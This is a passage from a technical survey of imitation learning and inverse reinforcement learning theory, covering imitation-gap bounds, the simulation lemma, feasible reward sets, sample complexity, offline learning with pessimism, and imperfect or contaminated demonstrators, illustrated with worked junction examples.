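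*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that the power $3/2$ is unavoidable. If $n\ge6H$, then for every learner there is a three-state problem in which the gap is at least of order $H^{3/2}/n$ with constant probability.

They explain the idea with four states. An agent waits in a lobby and moves to a fork with probability $1/n$ at each step, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. At the fork, a red button sends it permanently east and a blue one permanently west. The demonstrator's choice of button is fixed for each step but follows no pattern across steps. On average one demonstration reaches the fork at any given step, so the data don't show which button the demonstrator would press at about 37% of the steps. If the learner sends too many or too few episodes east, it earns less than the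 demonstrator when the reward is on the side it visits too rarely.

The missing entries behave like coin tosses. With $H=100$ and $n=1000$, about 37 entries are missing, and the number of red ones among them typically varies by 3. If each step in the east gives reward 1, the demonstrator's total reward is uncertain by about 0.17. This uncertainty grows as $H^{3/2}$, with a factor $\sqrt H$ from the number of red entries and a factor $H$ from the number of steps each entry affects.

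| Setting (deterministic demonstrator, rewards between 0 and 1 per step) | Lower bound on the gap | Best upper bound in these papers |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions unknown, with or without queries | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/n$ | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/n$ |
| Transitions known, three or more states | $H^{3/2}/n$ and $\lvert S\rvert H/n$ | the smaller of $\lvert S\rvert H^{3/2}/n$ and $H\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/n}$ |
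| Transitions known, two states | $H/n$ | $H\ln H/n$ |

If the learner knows the transitions, an optimal demonstrator does make the problem easier. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the gap in the four-state problem then falls to order $H\ln(nH)/n$ with probability 0.99. To match how often the demonstrator ends up in the east, for example, their learner presses red at the fork with probability equal to the share of red presses in all recorded visits there. On average over datasets, it ends up in the east as often as the demonstrator, to within order $1/n$. No learner can beat an optimal demonstrator, so the gap is never negative, and a small average means that large gaps are rare. With a general demonstrator, large positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average. Rajaraman and colleagues left open whether one policy can match the demonstrator this closely in all states at once. Such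 a policy would reduce the average gap to $|S|H/n$ in general.

### Why knowing the reward is not enough

The bounds in the table allow the true reward to be any function with values between 0 and 1. IRL usually assumes a much smaller class of rewards. If the learner knows the transitions, this assumption can remove the dependence on the number of states, as it does in feature matching. The dependence remains when the learner does not know the transitions, even if the class contains only the true reward.

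Suppose that 40% of episodes start at one of 1,000 equally likely junctions, and that the rest give the same reward whatever the agent does. At each junction, one button leads to a room with reward 1 and the other to a room with reward 0, and the correct button varies between junctions without any pattern. The learner knows the reward in each room but not which button leads there, so it has to guess at any junction it hasn't seen in a demonstration. Its average suboptimality gap after $n$ demonstrations is $0.2\,(1-0.0004)^n$, so it needs about 3,500 demonstrations to reduce the gap to 0.05. In a one-step problem where the buttons give the reward directly, a learner that knew the reward would need no demonstrations.

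*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves the general statement. For any $X$, there is a family of two-step problems with on the order of $X$ states and the same known reward, in which every learner needs at least order $X/\varepsilon$ rounds. In each round the learner may run its own policy and query the demonstrator along the way, but the round gives information about the buttons at only one junction, whether the learner copies the demonstrator's press or tries a button and sees where it leads. The bound does not apply when the learner already knows the transitions, because it can then plan from the reward without demonstrations. Writing a text word by word is one such case, since the next state is the text so far plus the new word.

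One way to restore the guarantee is to assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small class of policies. The number of demonstrations that behaviour cloning needs then grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. This helps only if the learner has reason to expect a pattern in the demonstrator's choices. Without one, the class must include every possible button assignment. For 1,000 junctions there are $2^{1000}$ of these, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693, so the requirement again grows with the number of junctions.

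The paper's own remedy is a class of value functions that contains the demonstrator's, $Q^{\pi_E}$. This function gives the expected reward still to come after each action if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, so it already reflects where the buttons lead. The learner must also be able to query the demonstrator in states that the learner itself reaches. The algorithm, OVI, learns the policy one step at a time. It runs the policy learned so far to reach step $h$, asks the demonstrator what to do there, and plays a game between a policy and a value function that tries to expose its shortfall. If total reward is at most $R$ and there are $|A|$ actions, the number of queries is of order

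$$\frac{H^5R^4\ln|A|\,\ln(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

up to logarithms, and the dependence on $\varepsilon$ improves to $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the class $\mathcal Q$ is convex. The number of states does not appear.

Without queries, the assumption that the value class contains the right function is too weak. The paper constructs problems in which the class has only two members, including the right function, and a learner with only recorded demonstrations still needs on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ of them.

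Learners that choose actions purely by their estimated values can do worse still. Suppose one button at the start leads to room 1 and the other to room 2, and the demonstrator would collect a reward of 1 in either room, so both buttons have the same value. The demonstrator always goes to room 1, so a learner cannot tell from the data which button gives the reward in room 2. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's route and has no gap after one demonstration. A learner that treats equally valued buttons alike goes to room 2 half of the time and may guess wrong there half of the time, which gives a gap of 0.25 however many demonstrations it has. A single query to the demonstrator in room 2 would remove the gap.

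## When the environment's dynamics must also be learned

Most of the guarantees so far assume the learner can compute the expected total reward of any policy exactly, which requires the true transition probabilities. A learner that has to estimate these probabilities computes slightly wrong totals and plans for a slightly wrong environment. It may also infer a wrong reward, because the reward that best explains an action depends on where the action leads.

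### The simulation lemma

Let $p_h(s'\mid s,a)$ be the true probability of moving to state $s'$ at step $h$, $\hat p_h(s'\mid s,a)$ the learner's estimate, and $J_r(\pi;p)$ the expected total reward of $\pi$ when transitions follow $p$. The simulation lemma compares the totals of one policy in the two environments:

$$J_r(\pi;p)-J_r(\pi;\hat p)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E^{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(p_h(s'\mid s_h,a_h)-\hat p_h(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\big)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

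Here $\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ is the expected reward that $\pi$ would collect from $s'$ onward in the estimated environment. The proof uses the telescoping argument behind the performance difference lemma. Along a trajectory in the true environment, the sum of $r_h+\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\hat V_h(s_h)$ over all steps equals the total reward minus $\hat V_1(s_1)$. Averaged over the actions of $\pi$, $\hat V_h(s_h)$ equals the reward plus the mean of $\hat V_{h+1}$ under $\hat p$. The actual next state follows $p$, so the expected value of each term is the difference between the means of $\hat V_{h+1}$ under $p$ and $\hat p$.

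Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, for every state, action and step, the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities sum to at most $\tau$. The term for step $h$ is then at most $\tau(H-h)/2$, and the total error is at most $\tau H(H-1)/4$. The horizon is squared because transition errors can occur at every step, and each can affect the estimate of all later reward. At the junction, only the first transition is uncertain. If a learner estimates the slip rate as 20% when it is really 10%, then $\tau=0.2$ there, and the learner estimates a return of 8 for always pressing left when the true return is 9. This error of 1 is well below the general bound of 5.5.

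This error enters the imitation gap through the saddle-point argument. Let the learner play the game between policy and reward in the estimated environment. Let $\Delta_p$ be the largest difference $|J_r(\pi;p)-J_r(\pi;\hat p)|$ over all policies and all rewards in the class, and $\Delta_n$ the sampling error in the demonstrator's totals, as before. The chain of inequalities now contains two extra steps, one for the learned policy under the true reward and one for the demonstrator's policy under the learned reward. The result is

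$$J_{r^*}(\pi_E)-J_{r^*}(\bar\pi)\le 2\Delta_n+2\Delta_p.$$

More demonstrations reduce only the first term. Suppose the learner knows from unlimited demonstrations that the demonstrator averages 8.2 steps on the street, but has tried each button only three times. With probability 53% it sees no slip and concludes that the steering never slips. It then presses left 82% of the time, which would average 8.2 steps if that were true. In the true environment this policy averages 7.56 steps, so the gap is 0.64.

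### The set of rewards under wrong transitions

Transition errors also distort the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards that make the demonstrator optimal. Earlier work that Metelli and colleagues build on gives this set an explicit form. A reward is feasible exactly when it can be written as

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1\{\pi_E\text{ never takes }a\text{ in }s\}.$$

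$V$ is any function of the state and step that is zero after the last step, and $A$ is any nonnegative function. The $V$ terms are potential shaping, averaged over the next state. The $A$ term penalizes actions the demonstrator avoids. Metelli and colleagues also restrict rewards to between −1 and 1 and require the demonstrator to be optimal in every state, including those it never visits.

Suppose we keep $V$ and $A$ but replace $p$ with its estimate $\hat p$. The resulting reward differs from $r$ by the average of $V_{h+1}$ under $p$ minus its average under $\hat p$, which is the quantity in the simulation lemma. This reward may leave the allowed range by $\epsilon$. Dividing it by $1+\epsilon$ brings it back into range but moves it a little further from $r$. Every feasible reward therefore has a close counterpart in the estimated set, and vice versa by the same construction.

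The Hausdorff distance between two reward sets is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and step. If the learner knows the demonstrator's policy, the Hausdorff distance is at most $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest value of $(H-h+1)\,\lVert p_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat p_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$. With ten steps and an $\ell_1$ error of at most 0.01 in each estimated transition distribution, $\rho$ is at most 0.1 and the sets are within about 0.18 of each other. If the learner also has to estimate the policy, it only needs to know which actions the demonstrator ever takes, not their exact probabilities, because an optimal demonstrator takes only optimal actions.

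This stability depends on leaving the rewards unrestricted. Suppose rewards may depend only on the state, as in Abbeel and Ng's work. One button leads to the street 50.1% of the time and another 50% of the time, and both otherwise lead to the path. If the demonstrator chooses the first button, the street must be at least as good as the path. A learner that estimates 49.9% for the first button concludes that the path is at least as good as the street. If the true reward is 1 for the street and −1 for the path, the nearest reward in the learner's estimated set is zero for both. An arbitrarily small estimation error can therefore leave the true and estimated sets at least 1 apart. Metelli and colleagues find the same problem when the reward must be the same at every step. If each undemonstrated action must be worse by a fixed margin, the estimated set can be empty.

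A large distance between the sets doesn't always harm planning. In the example with the two nearly equal buttons, a learner that wrongly prefers the path presses the worse button but loses only 0.002. The error would matter if someone used the learned reward in an environment where the agent could choose between the street and the path.

### What closeness of the sets is worth

If $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $r$ everywhere, an optimal policy for $\hat r$ loses at most $2H\varepsilon$ under $r$, by the uniform bound derived earlier. Metelli and colleagues use this fact to turn a Hausdorff guarantee into a planning guarantee. If the estimated and true feasible sets are within $\varepsilon$ of each other in Hausdorff distance, then for every feasible reward, including the true one, the estimated set contains some $\hat r$ whose optimal policies lose at most $2H\varepsilon$ under that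 reward.

The order of the quantifiers limits this guarantee. The safe $\hat r$ depends on $r^*$, and the learner does not know which reward in its estimated set is the safe one. For example, the zero reward belongs to every estimated set, and a planner that optimises it may return any policy.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that more samples cannot remove this obstacle. Even if the learner knows the transitions and the demonstrator's policy exactly, no algorithm can always output a reward that gives every policy nearly the same total as $r^*$ does. If a policy visits none of the demonstrator's states, some feasible rewards give it a total of 0 and others a total of $H$, so any single answer is wrong by at least $H/2$ in one of the two cases. The algorithms that seem to achieve such a guarantee take $V$ and $A$ as given and construct the right reward for each possible pair, which amounts to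 assuming that the learner knows the pair belonging to $r^*$.

### How many transitions the set requires

Metelli and colleagues, whose learner can query any state and action, prove that some problem forces every algorithm with Hausdorff error at most $\varepsilon$ and failure probability at most $\delta$ to request, on average, at least on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

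transitions, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$.

The two terms in the bracket come from separate families of hard problems. In the first, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action that slightly favours the good state. The learner has to find that action to know which rewards keep the demonstrator optimal, and the factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ comes from having to find it with high confidence. In the second, there are about $S$ possible next states, and each action slightly raises the probability of half of them and lowers that of the rest. There are on the order of $2^S$ such patterns, and Fano's method shows that identifying one takes about $S$ times as many samples as answering a single yes-or-no question.

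The second family matters because the guarantee must hold for all rewards at once. The learner therefore has to estimate the whole distribution over next states, with total absolute error about $\varepsilon/H$, whereas for one known reward it needs only a single number, the average value of the next state. Estimating the distribution takes on the order of $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each of the $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, which gives the product above.

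A simple algorithm, US-IRL, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. In each round it draws one transition from every combination and computes an error bar for every estimated distribution. It stops when the widest error bar is below $\varepsilon$.

For 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives $80{,}000\times(3+20)$, or about 1.8 million transitions. This omits constants, which change the number enormously. The theorem assumes at least 12 steps and $\delta\le1/32$, so it doesn't quite cover this example. With 12 steps and $\delta=0.03$, the proved lower bound is about 780 transitions, fewer than one per combination of state, action and step, while the stopping rule of US-IRL takes about 490 million. The two results agree on how the number of transitions scales, but they leave the number itself almost undetermined.

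An accuracy of $\varepsilon=1$ is also too coarse for planning, because over ten steps the loss bound $2H\varepsilon$ is 20, the largest loss possible with rewards between −1 and 1. Guaranteeing a planning loss of at most 1 requires $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 400 times as many transitions, about 740 million before constants. Much of this requirement comes from bounding the planning loss through a uniform reward error. In reward-free exploration, the learner explores before it receives a reward, and must then plan well for any reward it is given. Achieving a planning loss of $\varepsilon$ this way takes on the order of $H^3SA(S+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This is the same expression as before, but it now counts episodes instead of transitions, and $\varepsilon$ is the error in the total reward. In the example, a planning loss of 1 takes 1.8 million episodes, or 18 million transitions,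 even though the learner can no longer choose which state to sample from.

Komanduru and Honorio had earlier proved bounds for a narrower task, as Metelli and colleagues summarise. Their 2019 upper bound applies to state-only rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats every other by a margin $\beta$. It assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy and that every state is reachable in one step with probability at least $\alpha$. The bound is of order $\frac{1+\gamma^2\Xi^2}{\alpha\beta^2(1-\gamma)^4}\ln\frac1\delta$ trajectories, where $\Xi$ is the number of possible next states. With 20 states, all of them possible next states, $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the fraction alone is 6.5 billion. Their 2021 lower bound, of order $S\ln S$ trajectories, concerns picking the right reward from a finite set with two actions, not how accurately a learner recovers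 the whole feasible set.

### Grading rewards by how well they fit

Both terms of the sample complexity grow with the number of states, so estimating the feasible set is impractical when there are millions of them. Reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by assuming structure. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, show that this strong assumption does not help in estimating the feasible set unless the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy.

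Their counterexample, in the form given in *Reward Compatibility*, has a single step, $S$ states and two actions, A and B. In every state, the reward is $\theta$ for A and zero for B. If the demonstrator always chooses A, every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is feasible. If it chooses B in just one state, only $\theta=0$ is feasible. A learner that has not seen the demonstrator act in some state cannot tell these cases apart, so it needs at least $S$ samples of the demonstrator's choices.

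The feasible set jumps because a reward either belongs to it or does not. When the $S$ states are equally likely, the demonstrator that presses B once is only $\theta/S$ short of optimal under a positive $\theta$. With 1,000 states and $\theta=1$, that is 0.001. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace membership with reward compatibility, which is the demonstrator's shortfall $J^*_r-J_r(\pi_E)$. A smaller shortfall means a more compatible reward, and the feasible set consists of the rewards with zero shortfall. The learner must then classify any given reward by whether its shortfall is below a given threshold. An error of up to $\varepsilon$ in the estimated shortfall can cause misclassification only for rewards whose true shortfall is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold.

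Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the two parts of the shortfall from separate data. It averages the reward over the demonstrations to get $J_r(\pi_E)$, and it uses reward-free exploration followed by planning to get $J^*_r$. Up to constants and logarithms, an error of $\varepsilon$ for all rewards takes the following amounts of data:

| Problem | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
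| Finite states and actions, any reward | $H^3SA\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA\,(S+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Finite states and actions, linear rewards | $H^3d\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA\,(S+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Linear MDP | $H^3d\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5d\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ |

The linear MDP formula in the last row does not depend on the number of states. With ten steps, four actions, ten features, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it gives about 13 million exploration episodes, while the tabular formula gives 1.8 million for 20 states and 4 billion for 1,000.

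The learner needs fewer demonstrations if it has only a few rewards to check. For $N$ rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier union bound over a finite class requires $\frac{2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4N}{\delta}$ demonstrations. In the example with 20 states, that is about 880 for one reward. Covering all possible rewards takes about 112,000, because it is enough to check the $2^{800}$ rewards that take only the values 0 and 1.

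The 2024 paper also proves a lower bound that matches CATY-IRL's sample complexity of exploration in the tabular case, up to logarithmic factors. CATY-IRL ignores the demonstrations while it explores, and the bound shows that using them could not reduce the worst-case sample complexity by more than logarithmic factors. A similar construction gives the same lower bound for reward-free exploration, improving the previous best by a factor of $H$.

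### Why a good fit is not enough

None of this bounds the imitation gap, because a reward can fit the demonstrator almost perfectly and still make a bad policy optimal, as the diner and the faint path reward showed. Estimating the fit more accurately does not change that.

Lazzati and colleagues point out that requiring a reward under which the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one also fails, because planners are approximate. Suppose the demonstrator always presses left at the junction, and the learned reward is 0.001 for each step on the street. Always pressing left is then the only optimal policy, but always pressing right is worse by just 0.008. A planner with a tolerance of 0.01 may return the second policy and lose 8 under the true reward.

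The gap is small if every nearly optimal policy for the learned reward has an occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's. A learned reward can pass a compatibility test without having this property. To get a good policy, a learner can keep the one from the saddle point, for which the bound $2\Delta_n+2\Delta_p$ holds, and use compatibility to screen candidate rewards from other sources.

### Exploring while imitating

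Online apprenticeship learning merges exploration with imitation. In the method of Shani and colleagues, the learner runs its current policy for one episode before each small step in policy and reward, and updates its transition estimates. It explores through optimism, by adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, so that the policy seeks them out until their outcomes are clear. Averaged over $K$ episodes, the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ towards a floor that depends on the number of demonstrations. (The joint rate of Zhou and colleagues for a regularised game also covers unknown dynamics.)

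Exploration can be very slow when the environment branches. Suppose an episode has ten steps with four buttons each, and every sequence of presses leads to a different end state, so there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, end states. If the learned reward is positive at only one of them, reinforcement learning from scratch has to try about half a million sequences on average to find it. Min-max IRL repeats this search whenever the reward moves to a different end state, even though a single demonstration shows the whole route.

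A simulator that can start an episode in any recorded state lets the learner use this information. The learner trains its policy backward from the last step. At each step $h$, it starts from the demonstrator's states at that step, tries each button, follows the policy already trained for later steps, and keeps the best button. This takes 40 trials in the branching example.

The performance difference lemma, applied to the learned reward with the demonstrator's trajectories, shows why this works. If the action chosen at step $h$ is within $\varepsilon_h$ of the best on average over the demonstrator's states, the demonstrator's lead over the learned policy under the learned reward is at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_H$. This lead is the planning term in the three-term decomposition of the gap, so the learner never needs the best policy in the whole environment. *Inverse Reinforcement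 Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy et al., 2023) develops this idea and proves an exponential saving in the worst case. The method requires a simulator that can be reset to the demonstrator's states, which is not possible on a physical robot.

Interaction can only partly replace demonstrations, because a stochastic demonstrator requires at least on the order of $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations however much the learner explores. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* chooses a transition model from a candidate class and runs adversarial imitation in that model. The number of interactions it needs grows with the logarithm of the size of the class and shrinks as returns become less variable, so nearly deterministic environments require fewer interactions.

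When the demonstrator is deterministic, interacting with the environment reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Lazzati and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues obtain an improvement like that of MIMIC-MD (a gap of order $SH^{3/2}/n$ instead of $SH^2/n$) without prior knowledge of the transitions, by combining its estimator with reward-free exploration. With 100 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and an allowed gap of 5 out of 100, ignoring constants, the number of demonstrations falls from 40,000 to 4,000, but the exploration takes about 74 million episodes. This is practical almost only in a fast simulator.

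### Learning from a fixed data set

Often the learner cannot interact with the environment, as with medical records or logs of human driving. It has only the demonstrations and perhaps some episodes from another policy, called the behaviour policy. Some questions then cannot be answered, however large the data set. Suppose the junction demonstrator always presses left, and the learner knows that the robot stays on the street or path once it gets there. The data show that pressing left leads to the street 90% of the time, but not where pressing right leads.

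The true reward, 1 per step on the street, gives the demonstrator 9. Its shortfall is 0 if right always leads to the path and 1 if right always leads to the street. The wrong reward, 1 per step on the path, gives the demonstrator 1. Its shortfall is then 9 if right always leads to the path, but 0 if right always leads to the street, because pressing left would be the only way to reach the path. The data alone therefore cannot exclude the wrong reward, even though the demonstrator failed to reach the path in nine episodes out of ten.

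Lazzati and colleagues estimate both ends of the range, here 0 to 1 for the street and 0 to 9 for the path. Their algorithm plans twice, first assuming that every untried action leads to the best possible next state, then assuming that it leads to the worst. The amount of data needed depends on $d_{\min}$, the smallest positive probability with which the behaviour policy reaches any combination of state, action and step. After $n$ episodes, the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities sum to at most about $\sqrt{S/(n\,d_{\min})}$. Each of the $H$ steps contributes up to $H$ times this error, so the simulation lemma gives a total error of about $H^2\sqrt{S/(n\,d_{\min})}$. Setting this to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives $H^4S/(\varepsilon^2d_{\min})$ episodes, and the exact theorem adds factors of $\ln(1/\delta)$.

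In the example with 20 states and 4 actions, a behaviour policy that visits all 80 state-action pairs equally often has $d_{\min}=1/80$. The theorem then requires about 55 million episodes, ignoring constant factors, which is 30 times as many as online exploration requires. If one pair appears only once in every 10,000 episodes, the requirement rises to about 7 billion, even if that pair has no effect on the answer.

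The feasible set has the same problem offline. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) relax the definition so that the demonstrator only has to be optimal from the start of the episode, which makes its choices in unvisited states irrelevant. They then estimate an outer set, which contains every reward that could be feasible given the data, and an inner set, which contains only rewards that are feasible whatever the untried actions do. PIRLO, a version of their algorithm, ensures with high probability that the true set lies between these two estimates at any sample size. Someone with a hand-written reward can check it against both sets. If the true set does lie between them, a reward in the inner set makes the demonstrator optimal, and one outside the outer set does not.

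The inner set can be almost useless. If all the data come from a deterministic demonstrator, the set contains only rewards that give the demonstrated action the highest immediate value in every visited state. Such a reward amounts to an instruction to copy the demonstrator. At the junction, the set excludes the true reward, because going right might have been a more reliable way to reach the street. Allowing a shortfall of up to 1 brings the true reward back into the set.

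### Coverage and pessimism

Imitation needs less than this because the learner can stay close to the behavior in the data. The concentrability coefficient of a policy is the largest ratio between the probability that the policy visits a state-action pair and the probability of that pair in the data. With data from the original junction demonstrator, who presses left 90% of the time, the ratio at the junction is 1.1 for always pressing left and 10 for always pressing right. It is infinite for any policy that presses a button absent from the data. The error in a policy's estimated total grows with the square root of this coefficient.

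Pessimism uses this by charging for uncertainty. The learner subtracts a penalty $b_h(s,a)$ from the reward, large enough to cover the error that the transition estimates for $(s,a)$ can cause. By the simulation lemma, the penalised total of any policy in the estimated environment is then at most its real total. Putting these penalised totals into the saddle-point argument gives

$$J_{r^*}(\pi_E)-J_{r^*}(\bar\pi)\le2\Delta_n+2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E^{\pi_E}\big[b_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

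The uncertainty along the demonstrator's own trajectories replaces the term $\Delta_p$, which covered every policy. In 100 junction demonstrations with 90 left and 10 right presses, the typical error in the value of a press is 0.32 for left and 0.95 for right, which averages 0.38 over the 100 presses. A penalty that holds with high probability has to be several times larger. An untried button gets a penalty as large as all the reward it could bring, so the learner avoids it.

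Zhao, Wang and Bai apply pessimism to the feasible set. Their guarantee is for a mapping from each pair $(V,A)$ to a reward, so it covers every possible true reward without choosing one. They still require the demonstrator to be optimal in every state. Lazzati and colleagues object that the learned rewards are safe to plan with only if the data cover everything reachable or the behaviour policy is sufficiently close to the demonstrator. They consider these conditions too demanding, since a reward of 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for all others always makes the demonstrator optimal.

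Maximum-likelihood IRL can use the same idea, since errors in the estimated transitions distort the soft-optimal policy that the learner computes for each candidate reward. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds an uncertainty penalty to this planning problem. The method then favours rewards that explain the demonstrations as the behaviour of an agent that avoids situations where the learned model may be unreliable. If the demonstrator knew the environment well and deliberately entered such situations, the penalty misdescribes its behaviour.

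Linear programming can be used to infer rewards without assuming a model of the demonstrator's choices. A policy is optimal for $r$ if some function $V$ satisfies $r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)V_{h+1}(s')\le V_h(s)$ for all states, actions and steps, with equality at every state and action the policy visits. These conditions are linear in $r$ and $V$ together, so a solver can search for rewards that satisfy them. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses conditions of this type to estimate a feasible set of rewards from recorded trajectories alone. The method can also add people's comparisons between pairs of trajectories as constraints. These comparisons can exclude the zero reward, which satisfies the conditions on demonstrations for every data set.

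## Imperfect demonstrators

A user who wants the task done well cares about the regret against the true optimum, which adds the demonstrator's own suboptimality $\Delta_E$ to the imitation gap:

$$J^*_{r^*}-J_{r^*}(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J^*_{r^*}-J_{r^*}(\pi_E)}_{\Delta_E}+\underbrace{J_{r^*}(\pi_E)-J_{r^*}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{imitation gap}}\;\le\;\Delta_E+2\Delta_n.$$

The inequality is the saddle-point bound on the imitation gap. More demonstrations reduce only $\Delta_n$. At the junction, $\Delta_E=0.8$, and the average number of street steps in $n$ demonstrations typically differs from its true value by $3.84/\sqrt n$. After about 90 demonstrations, $2\Delta_n$ has also fallen to 0.8. After 10,000, it is 0.08, and the demonstrator's slips account for more than 90% of the bound.

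To get below $\Delta_E$, the learner needs a negative imitation gap, and for that it needs some information beyond the demonstrator's average behaviour.

### Five bad episodes in a hundred

Datasets often contain episodes from someone other than the intended demonstrator. Suppose 95% of the junction episodes come from the usual demonstrator, who earns 8.2 on average, and 5% from a faulty robot that always presses right and earns 1. The whole dataset then looks like the work of a single demonstrator $\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}$ who earns $0.95\times8.2+0.05\times1=7.84$. The saddle-point argument applies to $\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}$ without any change. If a share $c$ of the episodes comes from a policy $\pi'$, it gives

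$$J_{r^*}(\pi_E)-J_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\le c\,\big[J_{r^*}(\pi_E)-J_{r^*}(\pi')\big]+2\Delta_n.$$

The bias at the junction is $0.05\times7.2=0.36$. After 100 demonstrations the typical sampling error is 0.41, so the bias is hard to notice. After 10,000 the sampling error is 0.04, but the bias is still 0.36. A 95% confidence interval for the demonstrator's average that ignores the contamination would then run from 7.76 to 7.92, far below the true value of 8.2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bias can reach $cH$, which is 5 points out of 100 for 5% contamination over 100 steps.

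Maximum likelihood has the same bias. The recorded share of left presses tends to 85.5% instead of 90%, the estimated street reward tends to 0.81 instead of 1, and the soft-optimal policy again earns 7.84. In this example a learner could avoid the loss by optimising the estimated reward without the entropy bonus, since "always left" remains the best policy. That works only while the bad episodes are too few to change which button is pressed more often. If a demonstrator presses the better of two buttons 52% of the time, and 5% of the episodes come from a policy that always presses the worse one, the better button's share falls to 49.4%, and a learner that plays the more common button earns nothing.

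Sometimes no method can remove the bias. Suppose the demonstrator presses the better button 52.6% of the time and the contaminating policy always presses the other. The data are then split evenly between A and B, whichever button is better. A learner that presses A with probability $q$ has a gap of $0.526-q$ if A is better and $q-0.474$ if B is, so its gap is at least 0.026 in one of the two cases, even with unlimited data. Feature matching achieves this minimum by pressing each button half the time.

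### Copying flaws and exceeding the demonstrator

A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations to within $\varepsilon$ has a return at most $\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator's, but also at most $\varepsilon$ above it. Syed and Schapire's multiplicative-weights algorithm, MWAL, removes the upper limit when the designer knows whether each feature increases or decreases the reward.

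The weights are then nonnegative and sum to 1, so the worst case for the learner is always a reward that puts all its weight on a single feature. The game value, the lead over the demonstrator that MWAL's guarantee includes, is therefore

$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\min_i\big[\phi_i(\pi)-\phi_i(\pi_E)\big],$$

where $\phi_i(\pi)$ is the expected total of feature $i$ and $\pi$ may be a mixture of policies. The value is positive exactly when some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature at once. It cannot be negative, because the reward can move first, and the best policy for any fixed reward does at least as well as the demonstrator.

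The regret of MWAL's policy is at most $\Delta_E-v^*+\varepsilon$. At the junction the game value is 0.8, which cancels $\Delta_E$ completely.

This advantage disappears easily. Including a feature together with its negative makes $v^*$ zero, because no policy can gain on both. A trade-off has the same effect. Suppose pressing right saves a little battery charge, and the designer adds a feature that counts right presses. Every policy that reaches the street more often than the demonstrator presses right less often, so it scores lower on the new feature. Then $v^*$ falls to zero, even if the battery has almost no weight in the true reward.

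Syed and Schapire tested the idea in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at the lowest speed and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection algorithm reproduced both figures exactly. MWAL drove at medium speed with no collisions and never left the road. It also cut the collisions of a fast but careless demonstrator from 1.1 to 0.5 per second without slowing down. However, a version of MWAL given no demonstrations got the same results as MWAL with the bad demonstrator, so the improvement over the bad demonstrator came entirely from the signs of the features.

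### Copying actions with a classifier

Demonstration quality enters differently when the learner copies actions instead of matching totals. In 2010, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, analysed behaviour cloning with a classifier that predicts one action for each state and step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability, at any step, that the prediction differs from what the demonstrator does in a state the demonstrator reaches. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove two bounds on the imitation gap:

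$$2\sqrt\varepsilon\,H^2\quad\text{for any demonstrator},\qquad 4\varepsilon H^3+\Delta_E\quad\text{with suboptimality }\Delta_E.$$

If $\Delta_E$ is negligible, halving the bound on the loss requires halving the classification error, whereas the general bound requires cutting the error to a quarter. They conclude that good demonstrators are both easier and more worthwhile to imitate.

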